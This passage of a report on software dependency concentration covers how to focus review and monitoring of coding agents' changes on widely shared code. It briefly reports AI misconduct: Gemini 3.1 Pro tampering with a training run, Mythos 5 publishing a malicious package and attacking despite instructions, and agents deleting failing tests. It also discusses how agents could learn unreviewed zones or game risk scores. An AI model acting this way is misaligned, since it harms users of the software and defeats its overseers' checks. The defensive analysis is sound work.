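A very small share of packages supports most of the rest. Tsakpinis and colleagues examined 718,750 packages on PyPI in February 2026 and found that 730 of them (0.1%) accounted for about 80% of the total on a measure that combines fan-in with maintenance scores. Because the measure combines the two, the result doesn't mean that faults in those packages would cause 80% of all harm. The researchers treated 311 of the 730 as having one maintainer because their code repositories belonged to an individual.

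*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 1,077,946 npm packages from a September 2023 list. About 61% depended on at least one other package. The study found 2.15 million cases of a known vulnerability somewhere among a package's dependencies, and 23 vulnerabilities accounted for half of these cases.

In an earlier student project, *Node package manager's dependency network robustness*, Hafner, Mur and Bernard (2021) simulated package failures and reached a similar conclusion. They found that the failure of one npm package could affect 29.7% of the 782,332 packages in the network's largest connected part, and the failure of twelve heavily used packages could affect 60%.

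It is less clear whether dependence is becoming more concentrated. The number of packages that rely on the most popular ones has grown. The highest reach Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2018 was 166,086 packages. The 29.7% in the 2021 project represents about 232,000 packages, and Podder and colleagues have since counted nearly 1.2 million dependents for inherits. But npm also grew quickly over the same period, and these studies built their dependency graphs differently.

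Hafner and colleagues used the same method for each year from 2012 to 2021, measuring the share of the network that depended on each of the 100 most important packages and averaging those shares. The average rose until 2015 and then fell. The series ends before coding agents began choosing dependencies. For estimating harm, the growing number of dependents matters more than the falling share, because a fault that reaches a million packages does as much damage in a large registry as in a small one.

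The gap between direct and indirect dependence also varies by programming language. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, examined 50 popular projects from each of ten collections. The Java projects averaged 5.4 direct dependencies and 74.9 indirect ones, while the Python projects averaged 4.2 and 6.1. A project's own list of dependencies would therefore include about 7% of the total in Java and about 40% in Python. These are small samples of well-known projects, but they suggest that direct counts are especially inadequate for Java.

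### Versions, unused code and copies

A package graph usually shows the same arrow from Billing to Mailer whether Billing accepts every new version or has pinned an old one. Fan-in therefore overstates how many dependents would quickly receive a newly sabotaged release, and it would have done so in the LiteLLM attack. Arafat reports that seven of the ten collections by default create a lock file, which records the exact version of each dependency. The three exceptions are the main collections for Java, Python and .NET.

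Pinning also delays repairs, and old versions can stay in use for a long time. Robinson and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Cox and others in which 64% of dependencies were more than a year out of date. For a shared component, a team needs to count both the dependents that would take a new release today and those still running each old version.

Many dependents never run the code they include. According to *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), a 2021 study of Java projects found that 75% of dependencies were unnecessary. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes a study that used a stricter method and found a lower figure. Researchers recorded what ran during a particular workload and removed everything else, which cut 20% of the dependencies and 68% of the library code. They then substituted the reduced libraries in 988 projects that used them,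 and 81% still built and passed their tests. The other 19% may have needed the removed code.

Tools can find dependencies by reading the source code or by watching the program run. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) explains that tools that read the source code miss packages that a program loads only under certain conditions. Watching the program run catches those packages only if that run loads them. *Classport* (2025) describes a tool that watches a Java program run and shows which of its declared libraries it loads and runs. A team can use both methods and investigate where the results differ, but it shouldn't remove a component from the dependency graph just because one test run didn't use it.

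A sabotaged package could do damage even if the application never called it. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that npm packages can run scripts on a user's machine during installation, with that user's permissions.

Copied code causes the opposite error. If a programmer pastes part of Date into Reports, Reports relies on that code, but the graph has no arrow between the two. The copy would be safe from later sabotage of Date, but it would keep any fault already there and wouldn't receive the repair. *A Longitudinal Study of Dependency Reclassifications in JavaScript Projects* (2026) mentions 2022 research on hidden copies in npm, but a graph built from declared dependencies can't show how common they are.

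### A company's private code

Public studies count the dependencies between packages in a registry. Tsakpinis and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out use beyond the registry, which includes nearly all the private applications that companies run. If the four libraries in the worked example were public and the three applications were private, someone who looked only at the registry would give Zones a transitive fan-in of 2 and Date a fan-in of 1. Mailer, which every application uses, would appear to have no dependents.

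Download counts partly fill this gap because they include private users, but they also include repeated automatic downloads. They often rank packages differently from the graph. On PyPI, Tsakpinis and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between downloads and PageRank, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

A company can do much better for its own code, because it can see which files and functions use each other. Mathlib, a public library of computer-checked mathematics, gives some idea of how much this detail matters. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mapped 7,563 files containing 308,129 definitions, theorems and similar items. When one file imported another, it typically used only 1.6% of the other's contents. If ordinary code is at all similar, an edit to one function in a shared file would not affect most of the files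 that import it. Listing the function's dependents would show which files are exposed.

Searching the source text wouldn't be enough to find everything that depends on a component. In Mathlib, which is written in Lean, the language's own software added 74% of the links between individual items, and these links appear nowhere in the text that people wrote. Lean does this far more than most languages, but others also have connections that become visible only when a program is built or run.

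### Build tools, configuration and deployment systems

Zimmermann and colleagues usually left development tools out of their counts because npm doesn't install them with the packages built using them. They made an exception for eslint-scope, part of a tool for checking JavaScript code. In July 2018, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to release a malicious version of it. When the researchers included projects that used eslint-scope directly as a development tool, they found that it reached more than 100,000 packages and that 347 other packages reached even more.

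Other build tools don't appear in package graphs. Researchers usually make these graphs from the files where programs list the packages they need. A compiler or build script works on a program from outside, so the program may not list it. A deployment system, which puts finished software into service, often runs on a separate machine. Configuration files usually have no package name or version number, so a registry can't count them.

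These omissions include some of the components with the greatest reach, such as SolarWinds' build system and CrowdStrike's configuration file. Neither would have been listed as a dependency of the affected customers' own programs.

A team can add these components by following each application from its source code to the running service and recording every tool, script and configuration file that could change it or the checks on it. If the same script builds Shop, Billing and Reports, each of them should have an arrow to the script, giving it a direct fan-in of 3, the same as Mailer's. The script may be able to do more damage than Mailer, though, because it handles all the code that goes into each application. None of these studies measured the reach of configuration or deployment systems, so the team would have no published figure to compare with its own.

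Shared settings for automated tests belong in the graph for the same reason. An agent that loosened a test because it blocked a task could weaken the checks on all three applications without editing any of the seven components in the table.

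## Deciding which changes get the most scrutiny

Coding agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so reviewers have to choose which changes to examine most closely. Knowing how much other software depends on each component helps them choose. Researchers and industry groups have published several ways to rank software by importance or risk. Most of these methods were meant to direct money or find accidental bugs, so teams need to take some care when using them to guard against sabotage.

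### The cost of false alarms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's programmers and agents make 10,000 changes in a month and that two of them are sabotage. A monitor that reads every change flags both, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless changes, which produces about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in fifty is then sabotage. Investigating all of them takes about 51 hours at half an hour each, and a reviewer who has seen forty harmless ones in a row will probably start to rush.

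Now suppose that 500 of the changes touch shared components and the company runs the monitor only on those. It raises about five false alarms. If both bad changes touched shared code, the reviewer spends three and a half hours checking seven alarms and finds both. If they were elsewhere, the monitor never checks them and they go unnoticed.

The company could instead use the time it saved to check shared code more closely. If it is willing to investigate 100 false alarms a month, it can set the monitor's threshold low enough to flag 20% of the harmless changes to shared components. This should catch subtler edits, but the other 9,500 changes would still go unmonitored.

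Maintainers of public software already face this shortage of attention, because people now use AI tools to report security flaws in bulk. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026), the team behind OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained Heartbleed, says that messages to its security inbox rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the private security mailing list for its core had become "almost entirely unmanageable", partly because different people were using the same tools to report the same flaws.

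Checking AI bug reports before they reach maintainers reduces the maintainers' load but takes somebody else's time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for just six projects.

### The OpenSSF criticality score

The best-known public ranking is the criticality score of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Google's *Finding Critical Open Source Projects* (2020) introduced it as a way to connect important projects with organisations that could support them, and called this "a resource allocation problem". The programmer Rob Pike devised the formula, which gives each project a score from 0 to 1:

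C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))

Sᵢ is the project's value for one signal, such as its number of contributors. αᵢ is the weight of that signal, and Tᵢ is a threshold above which a higher value earns nothing more. OpenSSF's *criticality score* documentation gives these default settings:

| Signal | Weight (α) | Threshold (T) |
|---|---|---|
| Months since the project began | 1 | 120 |
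| Months since the last update | −1 | 120 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 |
| Organisations the contributors belong to | 1 | 10 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per week, last year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Releases, last year | 0.5 | 26 |
| Issues closed, last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Issues updated, last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Comments per issue, last 90 days | 1 | 15 |
| Mentions in other projects' commit messages | 2 | 500,000 |

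The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* works through a sample project with 4,000 contributors. The fraction for contributor count is log 4,001 / log 5,001, or 0.974, and multiplying it by its weight of 2 gives 1.95. The ten weighted fractions add up to 8.0 and the weights, including the −1, add up to 8.5, so the score is 0.94. The Linux Foundation gives 0.841 because it divides by 9.5, which leaves out the negative weight. Dividing by 8.5 is evidently correct, since the same method reproduces the 0.99107 that OpenSSF's tool gives for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers.

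Only the last signal, "dependents_count", is meant to count dependents, but it actually counts how often commit messages mention the project. OpenSSF admits that this is "hack-ish" and chose it because it works for languages such as C that have no central package graph. The signal contributes at most 2/8.5 of the score, or about 0.24.

The sample project would score 0.75 even if nobody mentioned it, because it has many contributors and frequent updates. A hypothetical library that two people from one organisation finished ten years ago was last updated a year ago and has no recently opened issues. It scores 0.35, even though other projects' commit messages mention it 500,000 times. A team that used the score to choose which changes to read closely would rank the busy project far above the widely used library.

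OpenSSF (2023) acknowledges that the score "primarily measures activity, not necessarily criticality" and that critical projects can score low. Coding agents make activity an even weaker sign. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *the mismeasure of open source* that an agent on a schedule can add a steady stream of plausible commits under a person's name, so a project may look well maintained when nobody is looking after it.

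Nesbitt, who has supplied data to several of these rankings, considers missing data their most serious fault. Most of the rankings record an unknown value as zero or drop the project. One listed the data-transfer tool curl at ten thousand downloads a year because it counted only the channels that report downloads. Nesbitt estimates that curl has about twenty billion installations. OpenSSF's published lists cover only projects on GitHub, so a component hosted elsewhere has no score, and readers could mistakenly conclude that it is unimportant.

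xz Utils, which an attacker later tampered with, shows how hard it is to judge such a ranking even in hindsight. In 2015 an earlier Linux Foundation project scored packages from Debian, a version of Linux, to find those most in need of investment. Nesbitt (2026), in *revisiting the 2015 open source census*, found xz-utils on row 254 with a risk index of 6 out of 13, "comfortably in the bottom half". Yet OpenSSF's introduction to the report on that project, Wheeler and Khakimov's *Census I Whitepaper* (2015), says that xz-utils was among the "riskiest" packages. Both descriptions could be accurate if the list of risky packages was long, but a team that could afford to examine only the top fifty would have missed it.

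Like a registry's graph, a public score doesn't show which dependencies a company's own products use. Google noted in 2020 that a dependency critical to one user may be one that another doesn't use at all.

### A score for individual functions

The criticality score gives every part of a project the same rank. Podder and colleagues published a finer measure in July 2026, the cross-level risk score, which rates each function by combining features of its code with the fan-in of its package:

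cross-level risk = code-level risk × log₁₀(fan-in + 1)

Code-level risk is itself the product of four numbers: the function's complexity (roughly the number of separate routes through its code), its betweenness among the functions in its own package, the number of other functions it calls directly or indirectly, and a number that rises with how often programmers have changed it.

Podder and colleagues call the third number "blast radius", by which they mean the function's own dependencies. Most engineers use that phrase for a component's dependents, which would break if it failed. A reader who assumes the usual meaning will think the code-level part already measures how far a fault could spread, but only fan-in measures that.

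They applied the score to the dependencies of express, a popular framework for building websites. The function readStream() in the package raw-body has a code-level risk of 8.33, and the package has 63,898 dependents. The logarithm of 63,899 is 4.81, so the score is 8.33 × 4.81, or 40.0. The function compile() in proxy-addr has a code-level risk of only 3.93, but its package has 261,831 dependents. Its score is 3.93 × 5.42, or 21.3.

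proxy-addr has about four times as many dependents as raw-body, and this raises its multiplier by only 13%. A package with a million dependents gets a multiplier of 6, compared with 4 for one with ten thousand. The expected loss from a bad release rises roughly in proportion to the number of dependents that install it, so the score greatly compresses differences in harm. Podder and colleagues compress fan-in deliberately, because otherwise one extremely popular package would dominate the ranking. They also tried three alternatives, including no compression, and the full rankings barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. That is reassuring about the list as a whole, but a team with little time cares mainly about the top few places, where the order could still change.

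Multiplying the parts causes a more serious problem for detecting sabotage. If any part of the code-level risk is zero, the whole score is zero. A function that calls nothing else has zero betweenness, like the basic libraries in the earlier worked example, even if the rest of its package relies on it. Podder and colleagues accept that the score may underrate such functions when they are complex. A simple check at the end of a chain of calls would therefore rank low, although Heartbleed showed how much harm one missing check can do.

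### How well the rankings found known flaws

Podder and colleagues tested the score on ten packages whose dependency trees (each package with everything it depends on) contained publicly known vulnerabilities. They ranked the functions in each tree and counted how many of the top few belonged to a vulnerable package.

| Ranking | Correct among the top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in alone | 20% | 20% | 23% |
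| Code-level risk alone | 50% | 44% | 42% |
| Both combined | 43% | 44% | 38% |

This result counts against simply giving more scrutiny to whatever has the most dependents. Fan-in did worst at every list length, and adding it to the code measures never improved them. But the test was very small. With three picks from each of ten trees, about 6 of the 30 picks were correct for fan-in, 15 for code-level risk and 13 for the combination. A difference of two picks is weak evidence that code-level risk alone is better than the combination, and Podder and colleagues present the test only as a demonstration that the method can work.

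The paper's other argument for the combined score is that it puts functions from different packages on one scale, while code-level risk, as the paper uses it, can compare functions only within one package. A security team needs a scale that covers multiple packages, but the test doesn't show that this one ranks the right functions first.

Fan-in was also at a disadvantage because it gives every function in a package the same score. If it ranks a function from the wrong package first, others from that package may fill the next few places. None of the rankings helped much in finding the faulty code itself. In early results, known vulnerabilities affected under 3% of the top five functions. A reviewer who followed the list would often have read the wrong part of the right package.

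Known flaws are a poor proxy for deliberate harm. Nesbitt argues that counts of published vulnerabilities mostly reflect how much attention researchers have paid to a project. OpenSSL and the Linux kernel have hundreds because experts constantly examine them, while a neglected library may have none because nobody has looked. A ranking can therefore do well on the test by finding code that researchers like to study.

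Accidental flaws are also more likely in complicated code, where programmers lose track of what they are doing, but a saboteur chooses where to put a flaw and might prefer code so simple that reviewers skim it. The test measures how well fan-in predicts where flaws are. Since fan-in is mainly useful for estimating how much harm a flaw would do, a poor result on this test is no reason to ignore it for that purpose.

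### Predicting which changes will cause failures

In *Predicting Defects Using Network Analysis on Dependency Graphs* (2008), Thomas Zimmermann and Nachiappan Nagappan tried to predict which parts of Microsoft's Windows Server 2003 contained programmers' mistakes. Their models identified ten percentage points more of the defective parts when they used positions in the dependency graph than when they used the complexity of the code. The graph measures also identified 60% of the parts that Windows developers considered critical, twice as many as the complexity measures did.

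Differences in measurement may explain why this seems to contradict the result for express and the other packages, where code measures beat fan-in. Zimmermann and Nagappan combined many measures of position inside a single product, while Podder and colleagues used one count from a public registry. The Windows study is now mainly of historical interest, but it suggests that a company may learn more from a detailed graph of its own code than from public counts of dependents.

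Some companies now score the risk of each code change when a programmer submits it. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu et al., 2024) describes models that Meta trained on past changes that had caused serious faults for users. Meta can hold back the changes with the highest scores until someone has examined them. With a fairly simple statistical model, the highest-scoring 5% of changes included 18.7% of those that caused serious faults, the top 10% included 27.9%, and the top half included 84.6%. Models built from large language models found about one and a half times as many of the faulty changes in the top 10% as the simpler model did.

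These gains are useful for a company that wants fewer accidents, but the simple model still missed nearly three-quarters of the harmful changes when Meta held back a tenth of all changes. The model learned from mistakes, and nobody has tested whether it would also rate sabotage as risky. An agent that knew what raised the model's risk score could also choose an edit that would score low.

A high-risk label can still be useful because it can lead to a second reviewer or a delay before release. But it is dangerous to treat a low score as permission to skip review. Developers built these systems partly to let safe-looking changes through faster, and a saboteur would want its edit to get that treatment.

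### Simulations of protecting the most-used packages

*Defending the Core* (Wang, 2026) simulates what would happen if npm gave special protection to its most central packages. Wang ranked a sample of 53,481 packages by a mixture of direct fan-in and PageRank. The top 1%, or 534 packages, got the strictest protection. Their maintainers would need two-step login and a manual audit of the code before each release, and npm would check daily that nobody had altered the published files.

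In one simulation, malicious code started in five of the 50 most central packages, with an assumed 40% chance of spreading from each package to the next one that depended on it. The code infected 1,977 packages without protection and 406 when the 534 were protected. The five starting packages were almost certainly among the 534, so the improvement came from limiting the spread after the first failure. Protected packages in the middle of the network blocked most bad updates from the packages they used, much as Calendar's maintainers could in the earlier example by checking new versions of Date.

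Wang cut the total further, to 131, by removing about 30% of the links in the graph. The removed links connected small packages to very popular ones that the small packages could perhaps do without. Programmers would have to replace the missing features themselves, and the simulation doesn't count the faults they might introduce.

Other simulations removed packages instead of infecting them. When an attacker targeted the most-used packages, 72% of the network stayed connected without protection and 95% with it. When packages failed at random, about 99% stayed connected either way. Wang concludes that protecting every package equally is wasteful. This follows if the aim is to keep the network connected, but a connected network can still contain a sabotaged library that damages a hospital.

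These results depend on assumed rates at which attackers would defeat the protections. Wang put the rate at 3% for someone trying stolen passwords and 42% for a malicious insider. Nearly all of the network stayed connected in the first case, and 85% in the second. A misaligned coding agent with legitimate access is much closer to the insider, since two-step login does nothing to stop it. Wang says dealing with insiders requires examining what the code does. The insider result therefore depends on the audit before each release, and the simulation doesn't show how good that audit would be.

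The PyPI simulation by Tsakpinis and colleagues concerned maintenance. By the measure described earlier, raising the 730 top-ranked packages to the highest maintenance score would bring 80% of the benefit of doing the same for all of PyPI. Choosing the 730 packages with the highest PageRank instead would bring 70%.

Existing funds did much worse by the same measure. The 277 packages that the company Tidelift fully supports accounted for 23% of the possible benefit, and the 97 that Ecosyste.ms supports accounted for 26%. GitHub Sponsors, which lets people donate to developers they like, accounted for 28%, even though it reached 20,433 packages, 28 times as many as the researchers selected.

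The comparison favours the researchers' selection, because they chose the packages by the same measure that they used to judge the results. It still shows that donations don't naturally go to the packages with the most dependents. It doesn't show whether the money would prevent sabotage, because the maintenance score rises with recent commits and work on reported issues, which an untrustworthy contributor can supply. Jia Tan's useful work on xz Utils, for example, would have counted as an improvement.

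### How Project Glasswing and similar programmes choose

Project Glasswing, the largest recent effort to apply AI to important code, began in April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. According to *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026), the first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

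Anthropic describes its choices in words instead of a formula. It added about 150 organisations in June, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Because Anthropic is judging harm to people, it can include a water company whose code has no dependents in any public registry. Outsiders can't easily check these judgements because the estimates for individual partners aren't public.

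Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update in May reported scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects that "collectively underpin much of the internet" and much of Anthropic's own infrastructure. Even after choosing these projects, the company still had to ration its attention. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says the company's teams contact maintainers based on how severe the findings are and how many reports the maintainers already have.

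By either of two counts, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in eight of the reported flaws by November. Anthropic said it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, whose analysis Poireault reports, used a different record, Anthropic's public register, and counted only 217 fixed flaws.

The quality of the reports varied too. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. That may not be typical. By May, security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the more serious findings and confirmed 91% of them. But by October, Anthropic was also sending thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

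Alpha-Omega, an open-source security programme funded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others, has described a two-level approach. Its staff worked closely with a small number of projects, chosen using expert opinion, the OpenSSF criticality score and a Harvard survey of widely used software. Automated tools then searched at least 10,000 other widely deployed projects, and analysts sorted the results. Its newer mission description includes small but essential components that individuals maintain, which the criticality score tends to rank too low.

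Red Hat's Lightwell focuses on the packages its business customers use. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation announced in June, coordinates repairs to "widely used" projects. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can request. The scanner could reach projects that every ranking misses, but only if their maintainers have heard of it and have time to deal with what it finds.

Wide use is the most common criterion, though these programmes mostly look for flaws that already exist. A scan could find deliberate sabotage as easily as an accidental flaw, but it won't catch an edit an agent makes the following week unless the project scans again or checks each change before release, as many Glasswing partners now do.

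### Keeping some checks everywhere

The case for concentrating review on shared code is strong if we count only direct harm. Suppose the company with 10,000 monthly changes has enough reviewers to read 500 of them very carefully, and that careful reading always finds sabotage. It could read all 500 changes to shared components, or it could read 400 of those and 100 picked at random from the other 9,500.

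In the date library example, a bad edit to shared code costs $80,000 and one elsewhere costs $5,000. At those losses, the second plan's failure to catch a fifth of bad edits to shared code adds $16,000 to the expected loss from each one. The plan also catches about 1% of bad edits elsewhere, which reduces the expected loss from each of those by around $53. It would break even only if bad edits were about 300 times as common outside shared code as in it, but changes outside shared code are only 19 times as common.

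But that calculation assumes the company has identified its shared code correctly. A build script or settings file missing from the dependency graph would be among the 9,500, even if every product relied on it. Occasionally reviewing ordinary changes with care could reveal such a mistake.

The known cases of AI misbehaviour also give a reason to look beyond fan-in. A monitor that covered only heavily used components would have missed both Gemini 3.1 Pro's tampering with a training run and the package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI.

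Another weakness of a fixed boundary is that an agent can learn it. If reviewers never read changes to internal tools, an agent with a harmful aim can work there knowing its edits won't be read, and it may be able to reach shared code from there. Random checks remove that certainty. In the example, a single bad edit outside shared code still has a 99% chance of going unread, but if an agent made 100 such edits, the chance that a reviewer would read at least one is about 65%.

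Random checks are also the only fair way to estimate how many bad changes the ranking misses, but the estimate is rough. If 3% of the other changes were bad, 100 random checks would find none about one time in twenty. A month of 100 clean checks therefore can't rule out a rate just below 3%, or some 280 bad changes. A company would need about 3,000 clean checks to rule out a rate above 0.1%, so random checks are much better at revealing common carelessness than rare sabotage.

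Automated monitors make the choice less stark, because running one on every change costs far less than having people read them all. People still have limited time to investigate alarms, but the company can divide that time unevenly. If its monitor wrongly flagged 10% of harmless changes to shared code and 0.5% of those elsewhere, it would raise about 50 false alarms on shared code and 48 on the rest. The workload would be roughly the same as if it wrongly flagged 1% of all harmless changes, but the monitor would be far more sensitive in shared code, where a bad edit would spread furthest.

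Human reviewers should then spend most of their careful reading on shared code and the rest on a small random sample of other changes. How large that sample should be depends on how far the company trusts its dependency graph and its agents, and none of these studies measured the best size. The company should choose the sample only after an agent has submitted its change, so that the agent can't know in advance whether anyone will read it.

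## Reviewing and releasing changes to shared code

A team can check a change to a shared component at several points, from before an agent edits the code to after other people install it. Each check takes someone's time, so the most time-consuming ones make most sense where a mistake would harm many dependents. Most of these checks are older than coding agents, and some work much better against accidents or stolen passwords than against an agent with authorized access.

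### Limits on what an agent may edit

The earliest safeguard is to stop an agent from changing shared code unless its task requires it. An agent fixing one application's invoices could have permission to edit that application but only to read the shared date library. If it decided the fault was in the library, it would have to ask a person for permission to edit it.

*Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the non-profit security organisation OWASP, recommends restricting agents to certain directories and flagging any change outside the task. It says the most common failure in reviewing agents' work is missing these changes, because reviewers concentrate on the change they asked for, but it gives no figures to support this. It also recommends extra care with build scripts, test settings and the instruction files that agents read in every session. A graph of package dependencies usually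 omits these files.

A limit on an agent's access to shared code works even if nobody would have recognised the bad line. It causes delays because people must answer requests for access, and busy people may start granting them automatically. The system should enforce the limit, because a written instruction may not be enough. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after being explicitly told not to. A limit doesn't help when the agent's assigned task is to edit the shared component.

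### A named owner and a second reviewer

Hosting services such as GitHub can block a change to chosen files until a named owner approves it. The owner of a date library, for example, probably knows why it treats midnight as it does, while a reviewer new to the code would have to work that out.

Studies of human programmers' changes support having experts review code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites research from 2016 in which modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. Another study linked low review coverage to more defects. These are correlations, and teams that assign experts may be more careful in other ways. Experienced reviewers also miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in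 code they approved.

A second reviewer can catch bad edits that the first misses. If each reviewer catches half of all bad edits and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 75%. The gain is smaller if both find the same edits difficult, or if the second approves mainly because the first did. A second review also roughly doubles the reading time, and many widely used packages have only one maintainer.

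The two approvals must also come from separately protected accounts. Otherwise an attacker with stolen credentials can approve their own change, as happened in LiteLLM's second compromise.

### How people review agents' changes

In public projects, the developer who assigns a task to an agent usually also merges its work. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied 9,427 agent pull requests from 1,391 projects, with data up to August 2025. They compared core developers, roughly the most active fifth, with the remaining, peripheral developers. Both groups merged about 72% of their pull requests, 6,819 in total. In 6,337 of those (93%), the same developer assigned the task and merged the result.

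Someone else may have looked at some of these changes first, but only 1,501 of the merged pull requests had any review comments. Developers left the agent's code unchanged in about three-quarters of cases. Core developers were somewhat more careful, modifying 28.3% of the changes they accepted, compared with 23.5% for peripheral developers. When the same person assigned and merged the work, core developers merged 11.2% without running any automated checks, compared with 19.1% for peripheral developers.

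How long a pull request waits and how likely it is to be rejected also depend on the project. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compared 10,623 agent and 36,102 human pull requests from the same 280 repositories, all from December 2024 to July 2025. Repositories differed in how long they took to merge or close pull requests from both groups, but the variance between repositories, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 1.76 times as large for agents (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, an agent's pull request typically waited 2.8 times as long as in an average one, and a person's 2.2 times as long. Rejection rates also varied more for agents.

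In that sample, 9.6% of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes and without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. Some developers may have read the agent's code before opening the pull request, which these records wouldn't show. Russo found that only 7 of 316 repositories had a stated policy on agents' contributions in force, although more than half had a file of instructions for agents.

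A company that wants to know how carefully a library's maintainers handle agents' work should look at that library's own record, because averages across many projects can mislead. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 human ones and found that the agents' changes touched fewer files. But when Russo compared the two groups within the same repositories, the median was three files for both. The difference in the first study may have arisen because the agents worked in different kinds of project.

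Reviewers of a shared component also need to consider code outside the change. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories and found that 6.5% named existing code that the pull request had not touched. The program that counted these references missed many, and correcting for its measured error rates would raise the share to about 9%, although that correction rests on a small sample. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, and this rise was not robustly different for human pull requests.

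Many of these comments pointed to something the author should reuse or follow, so comments about harm to dependents are probably even rarer. Reviewers may have considered the dependents without writing anything down, but a team that relies on this can't check whether it happened.

All four studies cover public projects, and private companies may have stricter rules. The data from Russo and from Cynthia and colleagues end in the summer of 2025. Agents have improved greatly since then, so people may have become more trusting when they merge code, or the code they merge may be more trustworthy.

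### Whether human reviewers can keep up

Kamalı and colleagues cite advice that people should review no more than 200 lines of code an hour. Suppose the hypothetical company from the previous section makes 10,000 changes a month, each with 100 lines. At that rate, reading them all would take 5,000 hours, or about 31 people reviewing full time at 160 hours a month. Reading only the 500 changes to shared components would take 250 hours, which is less than two people's time.

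Human reviewers can therefore probably keep up with changes to shared code at such a company, but not with changes to all its code. If the volume of changes rose eightfold, as it did for the typical Anthropic engineer, the shared code alone would need twelve or thirteen full-time reviewers.

OWASP advises that a person review and approve every AI-generated change, and that each change have a human owner responsible for it. Having an owner at least gives people someone to ask when a fault appears. But if reviewers must approve far more changes than they have time to read, they will approve many without reading them. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of five large projects in which reviewers left no comment on 64.7% of pull requests. Some of that code surely needed no comment, but another study they cite found that reviewers sometimes approve changes superficially because they are too busy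 and can't decline the request.

### AI reviewers that may share the author's faults

AI reviewers can read every change, and Anthropic estimates that its own AI review would have caught some of the bugs behind past incidents. Other evidence is mixed. In one study cited by Kamalı and colleagues, people with AI assistance found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones. Farrag cites another study in which programmers acted on comments from AI tools less often than on comments from people.

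Adding AI reviewers helps only if they have different weaknesses. If one reviewer catches 60% of bad edits, a second whose mistakes are unrelated would raise that to 84%, while a perfect copy of the first would add nothing. A reviewer from the same model family as the author probably falls somewhere in between, because similar training may make both miss the same mistake. This is more concerning if the author is misaligned, since the reviewer might have acquired the same aims.

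Models from the same family can still be useful. Claude helped the student who exposed Mythos 5's malicious pull request, although he already suspected the code.

A team can make an AI review more independent by using a model from a different AI company than the one that wrote the code, and by having it judge the code before it sees the author's explanation. Ogenrwot and Businge found that agents' descriptions matched their code changes about as well as people's did, but the study compared general meaning, a method that wouldn't reliably detect a single false statement. OWASP also recommends that a reviewing agent treat the text of a pull request as untrusted, because someone may have hidden instructions in it, and warns against accepting an AI's approval in place of a person's.

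In controlled tests, monitors have caught many deliberately flawed changes and missed some, so no single check is enough.

### Tests run by dependents

The forty applications' tests check what those applications need from the date library. Running them against a proposed version of the library can expose faults missed by the library's own tests, which check what its developers expect it to do. For example, an invoice test with a known due date would fail if the library began assigning late-evening times to the wrong day. The developers of the Rust programming language use this method on a large scale, trying new versions of their compiler on thousands of public packages.

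These tests are also harder for the agent to influence. OWASP warns that agents sometimes deal with a failing test by deleting or weakening it, and that tests written by the same agent as the code provide no independent assurance. An agent working on the date library normally wouldn't have permission to change the invoice team's tests.

The main drawbacks of running dependent projects' tests are computing time and false alarms. Some tests occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to the change, such as a slow network connection. If each of forty test suites fails this way 1% of the time, at least one will fail in about a third of runs (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). The team can rerun the failures and compare them with results for the old version, but with a thousand dependents this becomes a large job. The maintainers of a public library also can't run the tests of private applications that use it.

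Dependents' tests are best at catching faults that affect ordinary use. They would probably have missed Heartbleed, because few applications test how a library handles input they never send it.

### Automated impact analysis

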